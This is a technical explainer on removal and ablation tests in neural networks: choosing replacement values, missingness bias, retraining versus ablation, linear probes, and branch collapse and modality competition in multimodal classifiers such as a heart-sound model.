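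Replacing a branch's output with the optimal constant gives a good estimate of the information lost but a poor forecast of what happens when the branch fails, since a broken scanner, for example, won't output that constant. Li and Janson acknowledge that some disturbance may remain, because any value a component takes may carry information about the input. The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

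### Measurements in a language model

Li and Janson tested how much the replacement matters by ablating each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. In their prompts, two people such as Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply the name "John".

A further comparison gives each component the value it takes on the same prompt with different names. This counterfactual replacement changes the names but keeps the rest of the sentence, so it should cause little disturbance. Someone has to design a matching input for each task, which is easy for names but may be impossible for other tasks.

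The table shows how much the model's predictions change on average, measured by KL divergence (zero means no change), and how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the counterfactual ranking.

| Replacement | Average change | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Another prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
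| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Zeroing changed the predictions about 17 times as much as the optimal constant did. For the median component, the optimal constant had 11% of the effect of zeroing, 33% of the effect of using the mean and 18% of the effect of using values from another prompt. By Li and Janson's argument, the other three methods mostly measured disturbance.

For the median component, the optimal effect was 89% of the counterfactual effect, although the averages in the table differ by a factor of eight. The two methods therefore agree closely on a typical component, and a minority of components must account for most of the difference between the averages.

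The choice of replacement still matters when most of a network is missing, as in a keep-only test. Li and Janson searched for the 1,000 connections that best preserve the model's behaviour on this task, running a separate search for each replacement. When they replaced everything else with optimal constants, predictions changed 62% less than with means and 88% less than with values from other prompts. A keep-only test that uses means or values from other prompts may therefore make a branch look much less sufficient than it is.

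### Missingness bias in image models

Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey square, and many later methods black out pixels instead. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how blacking out pixels affects image classifiers. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but left them out of the input to ViT-S, a vision transformer, because a transformer receives an image as a set of pieces and can run with fewer of them.

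When researchers blacked out random patches covering half of each picture, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The black squares look a little like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S kept its predictions much longer, and when they changed, the new label was usually related to the old one.

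Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and it also affects explanations that depend on removal. LIME, for example, scores image regions by switching them on and off. The researchers ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The regions agreed hardly more than randomly chosen ones would. In another test, removing LIME's top-ranked regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as removing random ones.

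The bias may be weaker for whole branches, because blacking out a whole image leaves no pattern of squares to misread. But a completely black image is just as unfamiliar to most networks and may still push the prediction toward some class.

### Whether the replacement should fit the other branches

Taking a replacement from another random example samples the stream's marginal distribution, the values it takes across the whole dataset. This ignores any correlation between the streams. In ExoMiner, for example, this method could combine one star's full-orbit view with a close-up of another star's dip. A conditional draw avoids such combinations by using only values that fit the other streams.

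Each approach has a serious weakness. Suppose streams A and B always contain the same value, either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network outputs A's value and ignores B. For an example where both are 1, the scores are:

| Measure | A, marginal | B, marginal | A, conditional | B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep-only effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

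Marginal replacement correctly shows that the network uses only A. Conditional replacement gives B half of the Shapley credit even though the network doesn't use B, because A's value can be inferred from B. Removing a single branch with conditional replacement never credits an unused branch, but here it misses A's effect because the replacement drawn for A equals its original value.

Suppose the network also adds 10 to the score whenever A and B disagree, which never happens in real data. Marginal replacement makes them disagree half of the time, so replacing B this way raises the average score by 5. This increase comes from a part of the network that never affects the score on real data, and conditional replacement correctly leaves it out.

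Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement and argue that it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Suppose a network correctly gives the probability of a disease from a scan and a table. By the law of total probability, the probability given the table alone is the average of the network's outputs over the scans of patients with that table, which is what conditional replacement computes. Averaging over the scans of all patients generally gives a different number.

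That is a good argument if the question is what information a stream adds. If the question is what the trained network does with its inputs, marginal replacement seems better, because it cannot assign importance to a branch that the network ignores. Anyone studying correlated streams therefore has to say which replacement they used.

It is also hard to sample exactly from the conditional distribution. Li and Janson mention two approximations for images: sampling a pixel's value conditional on the patch around it, and filling the gap with a generative model.

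Inside a network, conditional replacement may be pointless. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. A conditional draw would then return nearly the original value and show no effect, while almost any other replacement creates a combination the network has never produced. They consider such a combination harmless if the later layers treat the new value like the old one, so they try to minimise the damage rather than keep every value realistic.

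### Training the network to expect missing branches

Another way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to drop branches at random during training, as Lluna and ShapKO do. The network then learns to treat zeros, or a special "missing" signal, as a lack of information.

Retraining the network with parts of the input removed can work well. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable when they removed patches. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest for the retrained network changed its predictions faster than removing random regions. Retraining made little difference to the vision transformer, which could already leave patches out.

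The limit, as with Lluna, is that the tests then apply to the retrained network, not to one a hospital may already be using. Li and Janson add that after such training, removal effects measure lost information more accurately but are also smaller, because the training makes the components more redundant.

This objection doesn't apply if engineers train the network this way before anyone uses it, since the ablation results then describe the network in use. There is good reason to train medical networks this way, because patients often haven't had all the medical tests that the network takes as input.

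### Credit for tests that a patient never had

Even a network trained to handle missing data can produce puzzling attributions. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies a network that predicts whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The network uses MRI, a PET scan for the protein amyloid, spinal fluid, a genotype, cognitive tests and demographic data.

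The study used 307 people with complete records, 91 of whom developed dementia. Kamalov hid every combination of the first four inputs, 15 in all, and calculated a Shapley value for each of the six inputs. "Phantom attribution" is the hidden inputs' share of the summed absolute Shapley values.

Kamalov compared five ways of handling missing inputs, training separate networks for each. The Shapley calculation also needs a replacement for inputs outside a coalition, and Kamalov tried both the training mean and values drawn from other participants.

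| Handling of a missing input | AUC with inputs missing | Phantom share, mean as replacement | Phantom share, other participants' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Estimates based on the observed inputs | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Training mean plus a "missing" flag | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Input left out entirely | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

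The 0% is an artefact, because when the mean both fills the gap and serves as the replacement, the calculation compares the mean with itself. With other participants' values as the replacement, the phantom share was between 12% and 23%, rising to between 28% and 45% when all four inputs were missing. For comparison, dividing the credit equally among the six inputs would give the missing ones 36% on average, and 67% when four were missing.

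Kamalov had expected the placeholder and the omitted input to get little or no credit. The paper's explanation is that a missing test can itself be informative, since PET scans and spinal fluid are not missing at random in this research cohort, where having these tests depended on the study phase, the site and the participant's consent. But the networks trained on people with complete records, and for these two strategies the training hid inputs at random, so they could not have learned anything about the outcome from a missing input.

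The difference between marginal and conditional replacement may explain part of the result. Suppose streams A and B are always equal, either 1 or −1, and a network is trained to output their sum. When B is missing, a well-trained network outputs twice A's value, since B must equal A. If A is 1, the output is therefore 2. If B's values are instead drawn from random patients, the output averages 1. The Shapley calculation credits the missing B for this difference, giving B a value of 0.5 and A a value of 1.5, so B's phantom share is 25%. B's credit comes from what the network correctly inferred from A.

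Phantom attribution can still mislead a reader who takes it as evidence from a test. Kamalov had language models turn the attributions into 51,200 reports for doctors, some of which cited missing tests as evidence. For the open-weight models, going from 0% to 100% phantom attribution doubled the odds of such a claim, so going from 12% to 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%. Naming the missing tests in the instructions helped far more, reducing the rate of such claims from 2.06% to 0.09%.

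### Repeating the removal with other values

A practical test is to repeat the removal with several replacement values and check whether the branches keep the same ranking. Zeros, the training mean and values from a few dozen other examples are easy to try. Someone with access to gradients can also try the optimal constant. The heart-sound study ran a version of this test with three replacements and reached the same conclusion each time.

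In the example with the branch that always outputs 5, the test immediately reveals a problem. For a patient with $a=1$, the removal effects are:

| Replacement | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 10 |
| Training mean | 3 | 0 |
| Other patients' values, on average | 3 | 0 |

Comparing the effects of different replacements helps explain what a branch does. If replacing the branch's output with zeros has a large effect and replacing it with its mean has almost none, the branch mostly supplies a constant. If using the branch's outputs from other examples does a lot of damage and using the optimal constant does little, most of the damage comes from misleading information in the substituted outputs.

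Sometimes only part of the ranking is stable. Kamalov restored each hidden input and counted how often the predicted probability changed by at least 10 percentage points. Depending on how the network handled missing inputs, this happened in 26% to 43% of cases for PET, 22% to 29% for spinal fluid, 20% to 26% for MRI and 3% to 10% for the genotype. The genotype ranked last under every strategy, but the ranges for the other three overlap, so their order is uncertain. Each strategy used a separate network, so some of the variation may also come from differences between the networks.

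If the ranking of branches changes with the replacement, the intended use may still determine which replacement to choose. A hospital that wants to know what happens without a scan should use whatever its software would send to the network when the scan is missing. If there is no particular intended use, publishing the effects under each replacement is better than choosing one ranking.

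## What removal leaves open: retraining the network and probing the branch

A suitable replacement value makes a removal test more accurate, but the result still applies only to the trained network that was tested. It doesn't show whether a network trained without the branch would do as well, or why removing a branch has no effect when that happens. Those questions need further experiments, such as training a new network without the branch, training the branch by itself, or examining the features it computes.

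### A large effect from blocks the task hardly needs

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compares ablation with retraining in networks that label every position in a long sequence. In one task, the sequence is a 4,096-position stretch of simulated chromosome, and the network predicts which of two populations each position comes from. Neighbouring positions usually share a label, so the labels come in long runs.

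The network is a chain of nine residual blocks. The first block reads 9 neighbouring positions, and each later block widens that span, which reaches 2,049 positions for the whole chain. Deleting a block passes its input on unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a replacement value.

Deleting the eight blocks that widen the span lowered accuracy by 0.351 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A new network trained with only the first block was 0.042 less accurate than the full one. Ablation therefore made the eight blocks look 8.3 times as important as retraining did. On real human genome data, the drops in accuracy were 0.292 with ablation and 0.018 with retraining, a ratio of 16.1. This ratio is rough because the 0.018 drop has a standard deviation of 0.0105 over three training runs.

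Tian traces the discrepancy to the normalisation layers inside the blocks. These layers compute a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole sequence and use them to rescale the value $x_t$ at each position:

$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Every position contributes to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which in turn affect every position, so even a block that reads only 9 positions receives a summary of all 4,096. If labels come in long runs, that summary is nearly sufficient for predicting them. On a simpler artificial task, Tian calculated that someone who knew only the share of each label and always guessed the more common one would be right 97.6% of the time. Perfect use of all 4,096 positions gives the same accuracy, while perfect use of 9 positions alone gives about 54.8%. A trained network with a span of 9 positions reached 96.7%.

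Occluding one position at a time would miss this source of information, because a single distant value affects a position's normalised result about 0.003% as much as the position's own value does. But adding the same amount to every value leaves the result unchanged, so the combined effect of all the other values must exactly cancel the effect of the position's own value.

Deleting a block also deletes its normalisation layers. The first block still has its own, but its weights were trained in a network with eight more blocks, so it can't compensate for the missing ones. A network trained with only one block learns to get the summary from the layers it has.

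To test this explanation, Tian changed only the type of normalisation and kept the task, the architecture and the data the same.

| Normalisation | Summary of the whole sequence at test time | Loss from deletion | Loss from retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Separately at each position | No | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
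| Group | Yes | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

Batch normalisation behaves like no normalisation here because at test time it uses values stored during training, which contain no information about the current sequence. When no summary of the sequence is available, deleting the branch and retraining the network without it give nearly the same result.

The loss from deletion is about the same in all five rows, but the loss from retraining varies. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, deletion left each of these networks with an average accuracy of at most 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The control is therefore strong evidence that the normalisation lets a new network work without the blocks. It is weaker evidence that losing the normalisation layers caused the trained network's drop in accuracy, because networks without a summary lost just as much accuracy after deletion. Deleting the blocks' other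 layers while keeping their normalisation would test the second claim directly.

Deleting only the six blocks with the widest spans was milder but also gave misleading results. The network kept 53% of its above-chance accuracy after deletion, compared with 93% after retraining. Deletion also made harder tasks appear to depend much more on these blocks, because the share of above-chance accuracy the network kept fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. With retraining, that share fell only from 97% to 90%.

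The problem is probably not widespread. Tian checked the code of thirteen published models and found only two with layers that pool over the sequence at test time. The summary is also less useful when labels change often. For a network that does have such layers, one extra training run with normalisation at each position is enough to show whether the ablation result changes.

### When to retrain and when to ablate

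Tian considers ablation, rather than retraining, the right choice when removing a component removes nothing else. The two methods also inform different decisions. An engineer designing a new network can leave out eight blocks if the smaller network does nearly as well after training, but someone running the existing network can't delete them, because that network fails without them.

Retraining can also hide what a network relies on when other inputs contain the same information. If a loan-approval network improperly uses applicants' postcodes, a new network trained without them may be just as accurate, but removing the postcodes from the existing network's inputs would reveal that it relies on them.

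Retraining also adds the randomness of training to the result, which is why the losses for GIST's three branches were hard to rank.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used retraining to judge attribution methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original drop must have come from the unfamiliar input.

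The remove and retrain (ROAR) test uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains new networks on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are replaced.

Most of the basic methods did no better than random. On all three datasets of photographs, removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. Two methods did far better than random: VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary, and a method that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image.

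Hooker and colleagues also use artificial data to defend retraining. Only 4 of the 16 features in the data contain a signal. When they removed the other 12 first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they started removing the four with a signal. They conclude that removal without retraining made useless features look informative.

The formula behind the data allows another reading. All 16 features share a noise term, which a model can cancel by subtracting some features from others. A smaller example with a signal $z$ and noise $n$ works the same way:

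$$x_1=z+n\qquad x_2=n\qquad x_3=n$$

A model might recover the signal by computing $x_1-\tfrac12(x_2+x_3)$. Setting $x_2$ to zero leaves $z+\tfrac12 n$, which shows that this model uses $x_2$, although $x_2$ contains no signal. Retraining without $x_2$ shows that the task doesn't require it, because the new model can compute $x_1-x_3$ and lose nothing.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, make a similar objection. They reproduced the poor results for gradient methods on three smaller datasets, but they blame the test. To score well on ROAR, a method must find every feature relevant to the task, whereas an attribution describes what one model uses. A model may leave informative features unused, especially redundant ones, and a network retrained on the remaining pixels can learn to use them.

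Negative scores make this worse. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image, and these often belong to features that two classes share. Suppose a hooked beak raises the score for "kite" by 1 and the score for "eagle" by 3. If both scores start at zero and there are no other classes, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 12%. The beak therefore gets a negative score for "kite", stays in the image, and helps the retrained network recognise kites.

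The original experiments partly support this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, so that the sign no longer mattered, the basic methods became slightly better than random. VarGrad still did much better than they did, so the signs can't account for the whole problem.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. Retraining just that layer is about 100 times faster than full retraining and stays closer to the model under study, because the layers that extract features don't change. In their tests, integrated gradients did best on all three small datasets but were hardly better than random for a transformer on ImageNet. For theoretical reasons, the researchers had expected integrated gradients to do well, and they treat the agreement as a sign that their test works.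 This is weak support, since such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice.

The same compromise could work for branches. An experimenter could remove a branch and retrain only the layers after the fusion. If most of the loss disappeared, the remaining branches must already have computed the features the network needed.

### Shapley values from separately trained models

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* combines retraining with Shapley values. Instead of removing modalities from one network, the researchers train a separate model on every combination of modalities. The value of a combination $S$ is the amount by which its model reduces the loss, compared with a model $\hat\mu_\emptyset$ that uses no modalities:

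$$v(S)=\ell(y,\hat\mu_\emptyset)-\ell\big(y,\hat\mu_S(x_S)\big)$$

Training a separate network for each combination of inputs avoids the main objection to Shapley values for trained networks. No model receives a combination that it never saw in training, and nobody has to choose a replacement value for the missing inputs. However, this method takes much more computation. Three kinds of brain scan form only eight combinations, but nine image patches form 512. To limit the computation in the image experiment, the researchers trained each network for only one pass through the data.

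The resulting Shapley values describe the data, not any particular network. If every model is as good as possible and the loss is the negative log probability, the average of $v(S)$ is the mutual information between the modalities in $S$ and the label. Suppose a scan and a table both provide the same one bit of information about a diagnosis. Each has a Shapley value of half a bit, even if the network in use doesn't use the scan.

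### Three causes of a zero effect

A removal effect near zero has at least three possible causes, apart from compensation by other components. The branch may be redundant because another branch supplies the same information. It may compute useful features that the later layers do not use. Or it may never have learned anything useful.

A keep-only test helps identify a redundant branch, which should perform well when it is the only one left. The test can't distinguish a branch whose features the network doesn't use from one that learned nothing, because the output is poor in both cases.

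To train a linear probe, the researcher freezes the branch, records its features for many examples, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain information that later layers could have used.

The probe's score needs a reference point, because even a branch with random weights passes on some of the information in its input. An untrained copy of the branch with the same starting weights is a suitable reference. If the trained branch scores no higher than this copy, the probe gives no evidence that training made the branch's features more useful, at least for a linear classifier.

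### The heart-sound classifier in full

*Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* uses these tests to explain why the larger spectrogram branch had almost no effect when combined with the waveform branch. The network is a rebuilt version of AudioFuse, a published classifier that labels heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The spectrogram branch is a small vision transformer.

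They diagnose "branch collapse" only if three conditions hold:

- Deletion: replacing the branch's input with zeros changes the AUC by less than 0.01, and by less than the AUC varies between training runs.
- Probe: a linear probe on the branch scores at most 0.04 higher than one on the untrained copy.
- Standalone training: the same architecture, trained alone on the same recordings, reaches an AUC of at least 0.80.

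The spectrogram branch met all three. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Test | Result (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Change in the full network's AUC without the spectrogram | −0.00005 |
| Full network with only the spectrogram | 0.487 |
| Probe on the branch after joint training | 0.800 |
| Probe on the untrained copy | 0.790 |
| Probe on the branch trained alone | 0.916 |
| Branch trained alone | 0.930 |

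The first two results and the last come from held-out test recordings, and the probe results come from validation recordings.

The untrained copy also scored high, so the probe's 0.800 is weak evidence that the branch had learned a good deal. Part of the copy's score may come from the dataset, which combines six collections with different shares of abnormal recordings. Predicting the label from a recording's collection alone gives an AUC of 0.787.

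The AUC from the spectrogram alone stayed near 0.5 when two other values replaced the zeros, so the zeros did not cause the low score. An untrained network scored about the same. The gap between the branch alone and the branch inside the network could also have come from the training settings, because the researchers had trained the standalone branch with different settings, including a lower learning rate. When they trained the full network with those settings, the gap shrank only from 0.435 to 0.430.

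However, a standalone run can fail even when the branch is able to learn the task. With the full network's original settings, two of the ten standalone runs stalled at an AUC of 0.79, so someone who trained the branch only once could have underestimated what it can learn.

The spectrogram is redundant as a source of information, since the waveform branch trained alone performs as well as the full network. But if the full network had only the spectrogram, it would do no better than guessing, although a network trained on spectrograms alone would do well.

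It is unclear whether the original AudioFuse has the same fault. The original paper reported an AUC of 0.861 for the full network, compared with 0.807 and 0.822 for the separate branches, so fusion seemed to help. The later study divided the recordings differently and found no such benefit, but could not establish why.

### Changing the starting weights

The AUC from the spectrogram alone never rose above 0.696 in any of the ten runs, so the spectrogram branch did not learn the task and then lose it. During the first two passes through the data, the waveform branch's weights changed 8.3 times as much, relative to their size, as the spectrogram branch's. This suggested that the outcome might be settled early in training, so the researchers tested whether better starting weights would help.

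The experiments varied whether the branches started with random or separately trained weights, whether those weights stayed frozen at first, and whether the branches learned more slowly than the rest of the network. The table shows five of the eight combinations.

| Starting weights | Other changes | Full network (AUC) | Spectrogram only (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.939 | 0.501 |
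| Random | Frozen at first | 0.940 | 0.406 |
| Random | Slower learning | 0.943 | 0.670 |
| Trained separately | None | 0.948 | 0.896 |
| Trained separately | Both | 0.948 | 0.934 |

Separately trained weights alone account for 91% of the improvement from all three changes together. As the researchers say, the other two changes add little once the branch starts from trained weights, but with random weights, slower learning alone achieved 39% of the improvement.

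The full network's AUC rose by only about 0.01, while the AUC from the spectrogram alone rose from chance level to 0.93. Someone who monitored only the full network would hardly have noticed the change. The improved network was not significantly better than averaging the predictions of two separately trained branches.

### Moving an artificial cue

The network might have relied less on the spectrogram branch because transformers learn more slowly than convolutional networks, or because the waveform contains the stronger signal. To test these explanations, the researchers trained the network with an artificial cue in one input that revealed the label, then repeated the experiment with the cue in the other input.

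On ICBHI, a dataset of breathing sounds, the branch without the cue was weaker in every run, regardless of which branch had the cue. On the heart recordings, the result depended on the strength of the cue. Without any cue, the network reached an AUC of 0.943. A spectrogram cue that predicted the label with an AUC of 0.825 left the waveform branch dominant, but cues with AUCs of 0.966 and 0.995 made the spectrogram branch dominant in every run.

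The dominant branch therefore seems to depend on the relative strength of the signals, not just on the architecture. The evidence is limited to this pair of branches and three runs per condition.

### Two datasets without a diagnosis

The researchers also applied the three tests to ICBHI and to CirCor, another collection of heart recordings, and did not diagnose collapse on either.

On ICBHI, neither branch alone did much better than a simple classifier with conventional audio features, which reached an AUC of 0.634. A branch that fails on such data may have had too little to learn from, so its failure doesn't show that joint training was the cause.

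On CirCor, the spectrogram branch reached an AUC of 0.564 by itself inside the full network, compared with 0.717 when trained alone. The probe also scored only 0.012 above the untrained copy. But the researchers had decided in advance that the standalone branch must beat conventional features by 0.05, and it narrowly missed that requirement on the validation data, with a margin of 0.048. It missed the requirement on the test data as well.

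The verdict on CirCor also depends on the choice of baseline. The margin was 0.048 over conventional features of the waveform, which reached 0.751, but would have been 0.072 over conventional features of the spectrogram, which reached 0.727. It seems fairer to say that the CirCor network showed a weaker form of the same problem than that it showed none.

### How one branch can stop another from learning

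The likely cause of these failures is modality competition, in which one branch learns quickly and leaves little training signal for the others. *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019) reported that the best single-modality network outperformed a network trained jointly on several modalities. If training always found the best possible model, adding a modality could not reduce accuracy on average.

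Joint training usually minimises a single loss, computed from the combined features. For a two-class network trained on the negative log probability, the error signal that reaches both branches is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At the start of training, $p$ is about 0.5. Once the waveform branch has raised $p$ to 0.99, the signal reaching the spectrogram branch is also 50 times weaker, even if that branch has learned nothing yet.

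*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) describes a related idea, the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that a network comes to rely on the modality it can learn from fastest. The paper measures the imbalance by blocking the exchange of information between branches and comparing how much accuracy depends on each modality.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that competition can arise in a simplified network with two branches whose features are added together. For each class, they track how strongly each branch responds to the feature that identifies it. Early in training, this strength $\Gamma$ grows approximately as

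$$\Gamma^{(t+1)}\approx\Gamma^{(t)}+\eta A\,\big(\Gamma^{(t)}\big)^{q-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is roughly constant and $q$ is at least 3. Strong responses therefore grow disproportionately fast. If $q=4$ and two branches start at 0.10 and 0.11, the second reaches 1.0 when the first is still at 0.23. By then the loss has begun to fall, and the slower branch hardly improves for the rest of training. The random starting weights help to decide which branch wins.

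The theory also explains how an extra modality can reduce accuracy. In the simplified network, the joint error rate is approximately an average of the two single-modality error rates, weighted by how often each branch wins. If separate networks have error rates of 2% and 6% and each branch wins half the time, the joint network has an error rate of about 4%, twice that of the better single network.

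Huang and colleagues prove that a losing branch, used alone, has an error rate of at least $1/K$ with $K$ classes. They describe this as almost random guessing, but with 100 classes the guaranteed error rate is only 1%, whereas random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. In their model, branches also compete separately for each class, so a branch can lose on some classes and win on others.

Their experiment fits this account of partial failure. They trained a network to classify products from pictures and text, then froze each branch and trained a new classifier on its features. Both branches did worse than the same branches trained separately. For some classes, such as "fabric", accuracy from the picture branch fell to zero.

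Later work suggests that a branch can contribute little for reasons other than competition. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* cites Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), who found that interactions in the fusion layers can mask useful features. The probe makes this explanation less likely for the heart-sound classifier, because if the branch had useful but masked features, the probe should have scored higher on it than on the untrained copy.

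Some methods try to balance the branches during training, but they helped the heart-sound classifier only partly. One method weakens the gradient of whichever branch contributes more, and it raised the spectrogram-only AUC from 0.548 to 0.608. Hiding one input at random during training also helped, but much less than starting from separately trained weights.

### Reading the tests together

The table lists the conclusions that different combinations of results support. The probe column compares the branch with its untrained copy, and a dash means the conclusion doesn't depend on that test. All the conclusions assume that the results hold across several training runs and replacement values.

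| Removal effect | Keep-only effect | Probe | Retraining | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | – | – | Large loss without the branch | The network uses the branch, and a new network can't easily replace it |
| Large | – | – | Small loss without the branch | The trained network depends on the branch, but the task doesn't require it |
| Near zero | Large | Better than the copy | Small loss without the branch | The branch works but is redundant |
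| Near zero | Near zero | Better than the copy | Branch performs well when trained alone | The branch has useful features that the later layers hardly use |
| Near zero | Near zero | No better than the copy | Branch performs well when trained alone | Joint training probably failed to develop the branch |
| Near zero | Near zero | No better than the copy | Branch performs poorly when trained alone | The data, the architecture or the training may be at fault |
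| – | – | – | Better results without the branch | Including the branch made training less successful |
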